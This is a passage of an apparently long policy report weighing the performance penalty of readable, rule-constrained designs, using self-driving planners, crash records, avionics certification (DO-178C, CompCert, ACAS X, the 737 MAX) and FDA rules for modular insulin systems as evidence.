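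This doesn't refute Rudin, because the simple model was a linear regression on a few key variables. Part of its loss must come from discarding the other variables, and a carefully built transparent model could use more of them. The targeted summary also depends on the regulator knowing which harms to look for. A lender's model could do harm in a way nobody had thought to check, and a person reading a scorecard line by line might notice it.

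The result is still a competitive threat to a company selling a readable design. If an authority can get what it wants by auditing an opaque model, it has less reason to keep that model off the market, which lowers the break-even penalty for the readable design.

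## What driving companies have deployed

Companies with vehicles on public roads have no benchmark metric to copy, and their mistakes can injure people. Most of the companies discussed here use hybrid designs, in which written rules limit what a learned planner may do. Only Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, describes a separate score that ranks paths as the truck drives, and Aurora learns most of that score from data.

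### Aurora's ranker

Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, calls Aurora's design a "proposer-ranker". The software generates many possible behaviours, scores each one, follows the best and repeats this many times a second. PDM-Closed, the fifteen-path planner, works similarly, but its designers wrote the whole scoring function by hand.

Aurora's engineers specify only part of how its trucks choose a path. They build physical limits into the proposer so that it never suggests a path a truck can't drive. They also give the ranker hard rules, called invariants. For example, the truck must not leave the road or avoid one collision by causing another. Bagnell says such rules help most in very rare situations, like a car coming the wrong way down an interstate, because expert drivers may never have faced them or may handle them badly. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024)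 also includes clear traffic laws, such as stopping at red lights, among these rules.

The ranker learns the rest from recordings of expert drivers. Aurora uses a maximum-entropy model, which in its standard form gives the probability that an expert takes path τ in situation $c$ as

$$P(\tau \mid c) = \frac{e^{R(\tau, c)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau', c)}}$$

where $R$ is the reward. Training adjusts $R$ to make the paths that experts took as probable as possible. If experts in some situation change lanes three times as often as they stay put, the reward for changing lanes should end up higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Engineers can look up that difference for any two paths. But unless $R$ is a simple sum of named terms, they can't find the weight on comfort or delay that produced it.

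Urmson says the score is learned because nobody can write it by hand. A rule for changing lanes is easy to specify if the next lane is empty or a car is right alongside. When the gap is small, the right decision depends on whether the driver behind is slowing to make room and how soon the truck has to exit, and he sees no simple set of requirements that covers this.

### Planners with a veto

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a learned planner to choose the car's path and then checks that path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model whose parts exchange learned features, so engineers can train the whole model jointly. The planner isn't limited to the boxes and labels that a traditional modular stack passes on. The model also outputs objects and road layouts in a form that people can read, which the car can use to check a path. A smaller model,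 trained to imitate the large one, runs in the car, and a separate validation layer verifies its paths.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that this layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it incorporates reinforcement learning, so some of the check may be no easier to read than the planner.

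General Motors has a similar design. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes guardrails that enforce physics, drivable space and safety margins directly on the planned path. GM also has cost terms that reward progress and penalise collisions, but uses them in training. Agarwal argues that an end-to-end network would still be hard to understand and validate with guardrails around it, so GM's model also outputs readable maps and tracks of other road users. He presents the design as a common basis for products from basic driver assistance to driverless personal cars, and gives no results from the road.

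Torc, a Daimler Truck subsidiary developing driverless long-haul trucks, trains its perception, prediction and planning modules jointly and adds deterministic, rule-based guardrails. It keeps the modules because correcting a single end-to-end network can make driving worse in another situation, and the company must then retrain and retest the whole network.

A validation layer that can only veto plans gives engineers much less control than a readable objective. In the earlier example, where a parked van blocked the lane, the car could move over or creep along behind the van. Neither option would cause a collision or break a law, so the validation layer would accept both, and an engineer who disliked the creeping would have no weight to change.

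### The end-to-end companies

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026) reports that Wayve's system also produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. The map may resemble the learned cost maps mentioned earlier, which people can hardly read or edit.

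Companies use "end-to-end" loosely. TimesLIVE says Waymo uses end-to-end AI too, alongside its rules. Urmson predicted in 2024 that any system described as end-to-end either isn't end-to-end or won't stay that way in practice. For instance, a network that imitates people will learn to roll through stop signs, so somebody will add code that makes it stop.

| Company | What picks the path on the road | Written rules at run time |
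|---|---|---|
| Aurora | A ranker with a mostly learned score | Physical limits and hard rules of the road |
| Waymo | A learned planner | Limits in a validation layer that also uses AI |
| GM | A learned planner | Guardrails for physics, road space and safety margins |
| Torc | A learned planner | Rule-based guardrails |
| Wayve | A learned planner with a safety map | None described |
| Tesla, Waabi | An end-to-end network | None described |

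Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz have both invested in Wayve. Mercedes has signed a production deal to use Wayve's system in future cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). Nvidia also makes its own driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, which outputs a path and a text explaining its reasoning (Autoware, *Autonomous driving stack architecture*). The text could help engineers find faults, but it isn't an objective they can edit. A carmaker could run either system with or without a classical safety stack beside it, so neither the deal nor the model shows that Mercedes or Nvidia relies on such a stack.

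### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end driving

In August 2026, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems fall short of the company's safety standard for a service of its size. He said Waymo had tried the same tools as its competitors and found that they had too few guardrails. Waymo's accompanying post gives no test results for the systems it rejected. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo, which has a head start.

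Axios quoted no rivals in reply, but Wayve had argued the opposite in July. Its vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told TimesLIVE that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers didn't foresee, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. Nissan, a Wayve customer, is still assessing the system's approach to safety before a planned launch in Japan in the year ending March 2028.

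Bagnell and Badrinarayanan agree that rare situations are the hard part, but Bagnell thinks rules are most useful there. Each is probably right about a different kind of rule. A general rule such as "don't leave the road" still applies when something unforeseen happens, while a rule written for a particular incident doesn't. But even the general rule can fail if the shoulder is the only way to avoid an oncoming truck.

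### Crash records

Waymo has by far the best-documented record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of all human-driven passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas, weighting the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Peer-reviewed papers have applied the same methods to up to 56.7 million miles.

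*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides an independent check for 2021 to 2024. Companies must report many trivial bumps that human drivers would ignore, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% definitely or possibly met that standard. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of these involved driverless Waymos, which drove about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates.

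| Crash type | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Police-reportable (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |

The intervals in the table are rough calculations based on the number of Waymo crashes in each row, and they treat the human rate as exact. The top row has the widest of Waymo's three intervals because it includes only about three crashes.

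These intervals leave out some important uncertainty about the human rates. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. The results also vary by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though the sample was small.

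No comparable rate exists for Tesla. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or driverless cars, but Teoh and colleagues point out that no national rule requires companies to report the miles driven. The regulators' data therefore can't be used to calculate a crash rate for either Tesla's supervised system or its driverless service. A rate for the supervised system would also be hard to interpret, because the human driver prevents some crashes the software would have caused.

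Tesla's driverless service has driven too few miles to judge its safety. According to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, Tesla confirmed in July that it had driven only 380,000 unsupervised miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin, where the service started, have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, which works out to about 1.2 over that distance. Even if Tesla had no injury crashes, average drivers would match that record 29% of the time. Tesla would need more than 900,000 miles without an injury crash to bring that chance below 5%.

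### Fleets and vehicle costs

Waymo operates more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo provides over 500,000 paid rides a week and aims to reach a million by the end of the year. Electrek describes Tesla's service as small and says that by some counts its fleet has shrunk.

A comparison of vehicle costs would mostly reflect hardware, because Waymo's cars carry lidar (a laser scanner) and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's use only cameras. If the extra hardware added $50,000 to the price of a car (an invented figure), it would add about $1.50 to the cost of each ride over five years, given that Waymo's fleet averages about 125 rides per car each week. An operator using the same hardware would pay this with any kind of planner, so it isn't part of the penalty for a readable objective.

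### Why crash records can't isolate the architecture

Waymo's own explanation of its safety starts with sensors and detailed maps, the subjects of the first two of its ten lessons, rather than the planner. Thirumalai told Axios that better AI can't fully make up for poor sensing. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a related criticism that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works.

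Where a company drives matters just as much. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A system that only matched human drivers in Phoenix would therefore appear 71% safer than human drivers in San Francisco. A comparison of Waymo in one city with a rival in another would be weak evidence about either company's software unless it adjusted for location.

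Waymo also changed its architecture while collecting the miles. It began with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to read traffic lights, and gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. The overall crash rate therefore combines results from several designs.

A useful test would keep the cars, maps and streets the same and change only the planner or the checks on it, as Look did in simulation by replacing UniAD's planner. Waymo could come close to this with its own logs by recording every path the validation layer rejects and simulating what would have happened if the car had followed it. It could then estimate how many crashes the layer prevents and how often it intervenes unnecessarily. Those estimates would be better evidence of the written limits' value than crash totals from another 100 million miles.

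### Is a partly readable design affordable?

The spread of hybrids is good evidence that these companies consider the performance penalty of a fully hand-written planner too large. Aurora's choice is especially informative because the company could have written its ranker's score by hand but chose to learn most of it. Torc says its industry's earlier trucks and cars, which combined learned perception with hand-written planning, got stuck on things as simple as a misplaced traffic cone. Autoware, an open-source driving project, still uses a rule-based stack by default but plans to replace the hand-coded modules with neural networks step by step. The last step is a learned driver with a "safety guardian", a hybrid that Autoware says companies are already developing.

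But part of the penalty comes from using many separate modules, not from writing the objective by hand. Waymo complains that a large collection of specialised modules becomes impossible to maintain as a service grows. A company with a modular stack has this problem whether or not its objective is readable, and the problem is partly extra development work rather than worse driving.

There is weaker evidence that a company can bear the performance penalty of a partly readable design. Waymo uses a validation layer, and its driverless service has still grown far larger than Tesla's. The penalty can still be significant. If a car makes ten plans a second and the layer wrongly rejects one in 10,000, the car will brake or change course for no reason about every 17 minutes. Waymo has kept the penalty small enough to run a popular service, but it hasn't yet had to compete with an end-to-end rival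 of similar size. Wayve's deals with Mercedes and Nissan, and its plan to put robotaxis on Uber's network, could eventually produce one.

The companies may also keep written rules for reasons other than performance. Agarwal says guardrails make a car's behaviour explainable to regulators, and Urmson doubts that regulators or the public would accept self-driving without a way to verify and constrain it. A company that expects an authority to refuse a pure end-to-end design will keep its guardrails even if they reduce performance considerably, so the fact that companies keep them doesn't show that the penalty is small.

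These deployments provide even less evidence about the penalty for a readable objective, since most of these hybrids keep written limits but let a network choose among the permitted paths. GM still writes down how much progress is worth compared with safety, but it uses those terms to train the planner. The guardrails in a GM car don't explain why it chose one safe path over another.

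## Avionics certification and the performance it gives up

Self-driving car companies largely decide for themselves which limits to write into their cars. Aircraft makers, by contrast, can't sell a new airliner until an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it. They normally satisfy the authority on software by following DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. DO-178C requires engineers to account for all of their code, though it doesn't require a readable objective. Accounting for all of the code has made flight software slower, and manufacturers have accepted that loss for decades.

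### How DO-178C works

Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst outcome sets the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives these counts:

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
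| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

Under DO-178C, independence means that someone who did not produce an item must verify it, according to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* reports that 43 of the standard's 71 objectives concern verification.

The engineers then write requirements for the software, refine them until a programmer can implement them directly, and write the code. They keep records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An assessor can use these records to trace any piece of code to the requirement it serves.

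Engineers write the tests from the requirements rather than from the code. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes the next step, structural coverage, in which engineers measure which parts of the code the tests have exercised and add tests if they find gaps. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which LDRA's *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis* calls obligatory at that level. For MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

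Take a warning that sounds when an aircraft is low and is either descending fast or has its landing gear up. One test can run every statement, and two can make the decision come out both ways. MC/DC needs four:

| Low | Descending fast | Gear up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
| No | Yes | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

The first two tests differ only in height, the first and third only in descent, and the last two only in the landing gear. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

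Reliable figures for the added cost are hard to find. Manufacturers keep their accounts private, and companies that sell certification tools or advice have an interest in the estimates they publish. The number of objectives is also a poor guide to cost. Going from level B to level A adds only two objectives, but it brings in MC/DC and requires twelve more objectives to be met with independence.

### Compiling without optimisation

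A compiler translates source code into the object code that a processor runs. Ordinary compilers also optimise the program, rearranging it to run faster. Airbus long turned optimisation off for its flight control software, as Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues explain in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (2011). The team included Airbus engineers and academic researchers, among them Xavier Leroy, who created CompCert.

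The standard allows compiler optimisation, but the developer must show that the object code does what the source code specifies. Airbus builds its flight control programs from a small library of standard operations, such as filters and delays. Without optimisation, the compiler turns each operation into one of a few fixed patterns, so engineers can test the patterns once and then check that every piece of object code matches one. An optimising compiler produces different code each time an operation is used, and Airbus considered verifying all of it too expensive.

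The fixed patterns waste time. To add two numbers, the unoptimised program fetches both from memory, adds them and stores the result, even if the next operation needs that result immediately. An optimising compiler can keep the numbers in the processor and do only the addition.

CompCert is an optimising compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled code does what the source program specifies. Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files from a realistic flight control program and calculated the worst-case execution time, the longest the code could take to run. The worst case matters more than the average because each task must finish on time in every cycle.

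| Compiler | Worst-case time compared with unoptimised code |
|---|---|
| Usual compiler, all optimisations | −18.4% |
| CompCert | −12.0% |
| Usual compiler, no optimised use of the processor's registers | −0.5% |

Unoptimised code took about 23% longer than the fastest version and CompCert's code about 8% longer, so the verified compiler removed roughly two-thirds of the penalty. In 2012, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues tested about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight control program, in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*. CompCert reduced the average worst-case time per task by 10.6%. The reduction was only 3.8% for the slowest modules, because many of them spend their time communicating with hardware.

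The penalty was much larger at the Technical University of Munich. In *Execution time analysis and optimisation techniques in the model-based development*, Nürnberger, Hochstrasser and Holzapfel (2017) calculated a worst-case execution time of 19.2 milliseconds with an unoptimised standard compiler and 6.5 milliseconds with CompCert. Airbus had less to gain from CompCert, probably because its engineers had already assigned registers by hand.

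Proving the timing also gives up some performance. With CompCert, the longest time that Nürnberger and colleagues measured was 3.6 milliseconds, and the calculated limit was 83% higher. Their tests did not trigger the code that handles faulty sensors, so the true worst case could lie anywhere between the two. Part of the gap arose because the analysis tool sometimes counted two functions as running in the same cycle when the program allowed only one. Rewriting one part of the program to make this restriction explicit cut the calculated time by 44%.

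CompCert had its first public release in 2008, but no developer claimed certification credit for using it on critical avionics software until 2026, when one did so for a computer in ATR's 42 and 72 turboprops. The credit lets checks on the source code replace some tests of the object code, according to an announcement by AbsInt, which sells CompCert, carried in Aerospace Innovations as *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026). Some of the performance penalty remains. In Monniaux (2023), *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, code compiled by a version of CompCert with extra optimisations still used 8% to 29% more processor cycles on average than code from a common unverified compiler, depending on the chip.

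### Processor cores that add nothing

A multicore processor can run several programs at once, but its cores share memory and internal connections. If two programs need the same memory at the same moment, one must wait. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021) cites an experiment in which a program written to obstruct a shared cache slowed another program 300-fold. No normal flight program would do this, but the developer must prove a limit on the slowdown in every situation. The chip's maker may not disclose enough about its design to rule out severe slowdowns.

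Suppose a chip has $m$ cores and interference could make each program take $k$ times as long. The work that the developer can guarantee, measured in single cores, is

$$\frac{m}{k}$$

If worst-case time rises fourfold when four cores run together, the chip can guarantee only as much work as one core running alone. Jaenicke (2020), in a sponsored article about Green Hills Software's operating system, puts the increase in worst-case time at 8 to 13 times. At eight times, four cores would guarantee only half the work of one. Avionics developers have commonly responded by switching off all but one core, which gives up as much as 75% of a four-core chip's capacity.

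EASA and the FAA now explain how a developer can use the other cores. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (AC 20-193, 2024) each describe one acceptable approach and let developers propose another. Under the FAA's approach, a developer using two or more cores at level A or B must identify every channel through which programs could interfere with each other, limit the interference and show that total demand never exceeds what the chip can supply. If the system strictly separates programs in both time and resources, the developer can test each one alone. Otherwise, the developer must run all the software while testing any program still exposed to interference.

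The FAA leaves out simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions, saying that industry and the authorities don't yet know enough about it. Desktop computers have had the feature since the early 2000s. According to Green Hills Software's *Multicore Execution at DO-178C DAL A*, the first civil certification of level A software on multiple cores came in 2021, about 16 years after multicore chips reached desktop computers.

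These figures measure how much performance firms give up to make software predictable and traceable. A design with a readable objective could avoid much of that loss by running on ordinary hardware, but the figures are still useful as examples of very large penalties that firms have borne.

### A collision-avoidance system with a written objective

Large airliners carry TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. Aerospace America describes the TCAS software as a long series of "if-then" statements. People can read these rules but won't find in them how many false alarms are worth one avoided collision. The rules are also hard to modify.

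The FAA sponsored a successor, ACAS X, which starts from that trade-off. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories as Aircraft Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (2022) explains that it treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. Engineers write down the cost of a collision, an alert and other events. A computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter to find the lowest expected cost $J$ in each state $s$:

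$$J(s) = \min_a \Big[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J(s') \Big]$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $P$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The results go into a table. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, looks up the costs and picks the action with the lowest cost.

In a made-up example, a system assigns a penalty of 1 to a collision and 0.01 to an alert. Alerting now leaves a 0.5% risk of collision, so its expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. If the system waits, there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft turns away. Otherwise the system must alert late, with a 2% risk of collision. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.4 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.012, so the system waits. If engineers lower the alert penalty to 0.001, the expected penalty is 0.006 for alerting now and 0.0084 for waiting,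 so the system alerts at once.

ACAS X's developers made changes of this kind for 15 months, after finding that pilots and controllers needed more than low collision risk and few alerts. In simulations they reported in 2013, ACAS X had 59% less collision risk than TCAS, a 59% lower alert rate and 28% fewer disruptive alerts. TCAS already performed well. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters and found that the current version of TCAS reduces the risk of a near mid-air collision to 1.59% of what it would otherwise be, provided both crews follow its instructions.

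TCAS is slightly more effective than ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, when both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system and are between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. ACAS Xa also gives instructions in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS, though the encounters in which it gives none involve aircraft that converge very slowly. All these results depend on how well the simulated encounters resemble real ones, much as the driving results depended on nuPlan's traffic.

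RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, and the FAA has since set out how manufacturers can get equipment approved. A design with an explicit objective can therefore pass aviation certification and outperform its predecessor. But the predecessor was a set of hand-written rules, so the comparison can't show how ACAS X would perform against a fully learned system. Collision avoidance also suits a written objective unusually well, because a few numbers describe an encounter and the system has only a few instructions to choose from.

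Compatibility also limits the design of ACAS Xa, which gives the same kinds of vertical instructions as TCAS to avoid confusing or retraining pilots, even if another manoeuvre might sometimes work better. Replacing TCAS is also slow. In July 2025, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* still described ACAS X as an upgrade under test.

### Machine learning and run-time monitors

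DO-178C works badly for a trained network. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, so a handful of tests could cover all of it while revealing almost nothing about how the network behaves. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposes "learning assurance", in which a developer defines the conditions the network must work in, shows that the training data represent them, and tests whether the network generalises to new data. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also separates systems that have finished learning from those still learning, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have jointly drafted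 a development standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

This work focuses on data, training and testing rather than on whether people can read a system's objective. If authorities accept evidence about those things for critical functions, access rules will give designs with readable objectives less protection.

A drone version of ACAS X suggests how the two approaches could be combined. Its tables took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained small neural networks to imitate them in a few megabytes. Others then used mathematical tools to check some of the networks' safety properties. As with the insulin controller that a network learned to copy, engineers could compare the networks with the explicit original.

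In run-time assurance, a developer leaves the complex component largely unproven and adds a simple monitor that can hand control to a trusted backup. The FAA's multicore guidance suggests a similar "safety net", independent of the processor, to detect failures and contain them. According to AbsInt, a safety pilot does this job on the Munich institute's test aircraft and can disconnect the experimental flight controls at any time.

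Say a drone must not cross a boundary. The monitor has to take over while the drone still has room to stop, at a distance of

$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before braking and $b$ the backup's braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking of 4 m/s², the monitor must act 60 metres from the boundary. If the backup can brake at only 2 m/s², it must act at 110 metres, even if the complex controller could have turned safely much later. The performance penalty therefore depends largely on how good the trusted backup is.

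A monitor can greatly improve safety. If the complex component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in a million, a dangerous error gets through once in a billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the two fail independently. A monitor that reads the same broken sensor as the component it guards may miss every error the sensor causes.

The result is a hybrid design, with the same limited readability as a self-driving car with guardrails.

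### Why manufacturers could bear the penalty

No airline can buy a faster, uncertified flight computer, so a manufacturer that gives up speed for certification loses no sales to one that doesn't. Its certified rivals face much the same rules and so much the same penalty. Most small drones, by contrast, can fly without this kind of certification, and their makers commonly use optimising compilers and multicore chips.

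Slow software also has little effect on fuel use, range, reliability and price, the main things airlines consider when choosing aircraft. If slower code required an extra $20,000 of computing hardware (an invented figure), it would add 0.04% to the price of a $50 million aircraft. The penalty is more serious when it limits what the aircraft can do. For example, Munich's unoptimised software approached its time limits as the institute added functions, according to AbsInt. A faster processor doesn't always solve this, because faster chips tend to be harder to analyse. Bedin França and colleagues chose a single-core chip partly because it was easier to verify.

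Manufacturers can also spread the cost of certification over decades of sales. A frontier AI developer couldn't, because it replaces its leading model within months. But long product lives give a manufacturer a strong reason to modify an old design rather than certify a new one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX

In 2011, Boeing was losing orders to Airbus's more efficient A320neo and decided to put larger engines on the 737, which had first flown in 1967. The engines' size and position changed how the new version, the 737 MAX, handled in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that it was too high. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle enough like earlier 737s that pilots wouldn't need simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it.

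In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The software had done what its requirements specified. Boeing's safety analysis had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and important FAA officials didn't know about the change. Boeing employees carried out much of the review on the FAA's behalf.

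DO-178C mainly checks software against its requirements. Investigators have rarely, if ever, blamed an airliner crash on code that failed to implement its requirements correctly, so certification seems to work for what it checks most thoroughly. It would have done little to prevent the 737 MAX crashes, because the mistakes there were in the requirements and the hazard rating. An independent engineer must check level A code, but Boeing, which had the most to gain from a lower hazard rating, had great influence over the rating that set the software's level.

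MCAS also shows that a readable design and an access rule protect the public only if the authority is willing to refuse access. The system's logic was simple, and anyone with the full specification could have seen that it relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it, but the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

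Readable logic did make the repair easy to specify. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. The FAA still kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months while it reviewed these changes, the rest of the flight control system and the pilot training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

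## Medical device approval: modular insulin systems and opaque diagnostic software

Like the aviation authorities, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a product off the market until its maker supplies enough evidence. Its rules for automated insulin systems let companies sell the glucose monitor, pump and dosing software separately. It has also authorised more than a thousand AI products that analyse medical images, many of them neural networks that nobody can interpret. The FDA did not require an inspectable objective for either the insulin systems or the imaging products.

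### Separate rules for monitors, pumps and controllers

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new type of device starts in class III, the highest, however safe it is, and its maker must normally go through premarket approval, the most demanding review. The maker can instead ask the agency to put the device in a lower class through the De Novo process. Makers of similar devices can then use the cheaper 510(k) route by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

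Three De Novo requests created the categories for insulin systems:

| Part | First product | Decision | Days from request to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose monitor | Dexcom G6 | March 2018 | 109 |
| Pump | Tandem t:slim X2 | February 2019 | 108 |
| Dosing controller | Tandem Control-IQ | December 2019 | 151 |

Older monitors were in class III, according to the diabetes research organisation T1D Exchange. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) moved the new type to class II and set numerical limits on its accuracy. The maker compares the monitor's readings with laboratory blood tests, and more than a minimum share must be close to the laboratory value:

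| Monitor's reading | Minimum share within 15 | Minimum share within 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% | 99% |

The margins of 15 and 40 are in mg/dL for the lowest range and in percent for the other two. Over the whole range, more than 87% of readings must be within 20% of the true value. The monitor must never show less than 70 mg/dL when the true value is above 180 mg/dL, or more than 180 when the true value is below 70.

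A good result in a small study isn't enough, because the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval has to exceed each percentage limit. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent readings is within 20%, the last requirement is roughly

$$\hat p - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} > 0.87$$

A monitor with 90% of its readings within 20% would fail after 200 readings, when the lower confidence bound is 86.5%, and pass after 1,000, when it is 88.4%. A real study needs more readings because those from the same person resemble each other. Because of these limits, the maker of a dosing controller knows roughly how wrong a reading may be, whichever monitor supplies it.

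FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) has no such thresholds. The maker specifies the pump's accuracy, tests it under changes in temperature and pressure, and publishes the results in the labelling. The pump must detect blockages. If it loses contact with the controller, it must keep the patient safe, for example by returning to a pre-programmed rate.

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data from the kind of patients who will use the controller, a study showing that they can use it safely, and an analysis linking every hazard to a tested safeguard. It does not address how the software chooses a dose. A controller with a written cost function could qualify, and so could the neural network that the University of Virginia trained to copy one, if its clinical results were good enough.

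The controller takes readings from a monitor and sends commands to a pump. The FDA must have cleared both devices in their own categories, unless it accepts an alternative. The controller's maker must specify how well connected devices have to perform, test the connection and list in the labelling which combinations patients may use. It must also agree with the other makers on who handles complaints and reports injuries. The pump and the controller each log commands and faults. If a patient receives too much insulin, the logs should show whether the controller ordered too much or the pump delivered more than was ordered.

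### More makers, but limited mixing

Until December 2019, Medtronic's 670G was the only system on the US market that could both raise and lower insulin delivery automatically. The FDA had approved it as a package of Medtronic's own monitor, pump and software.

Several companies have since entered the new categories. Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 met the same monitor requirements as Dexcom's G6, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes copies of FDA documents. Innolitics' *Eversense AP CGM System* describes a six-month implanted monitor, in a closely related category, that can also supply readings to automated insulin systems. Tidepool, a non-profit that makes no hardware, won clearance for a controller in 2023. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm as a controller. Even Medtronic now uses this route. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers a Medtronic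 algorithm that anticipates low glucose and works with a compatible pump.

Many patients still get the pump and the controller from the same company. Tandem sells both, and Insulet installs its algorithm on the pump itself. It is also hard to say how much of the growth the rules caused. Dexcom and Tandem asked for the categories, so they presumably already expected a market for interoperable parts.

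The rules reduce the number of reviews once there are several makers. Three monitors, three pumps and three controllers can form 27 systems, which would take 27 submissions to review individually, while reviewing the parts takes nine. With only one of each, the modular route needs three submissions instead of one. Controller makers still have to test the pairings they list, so total work falls proportionally less than the number of submissions.

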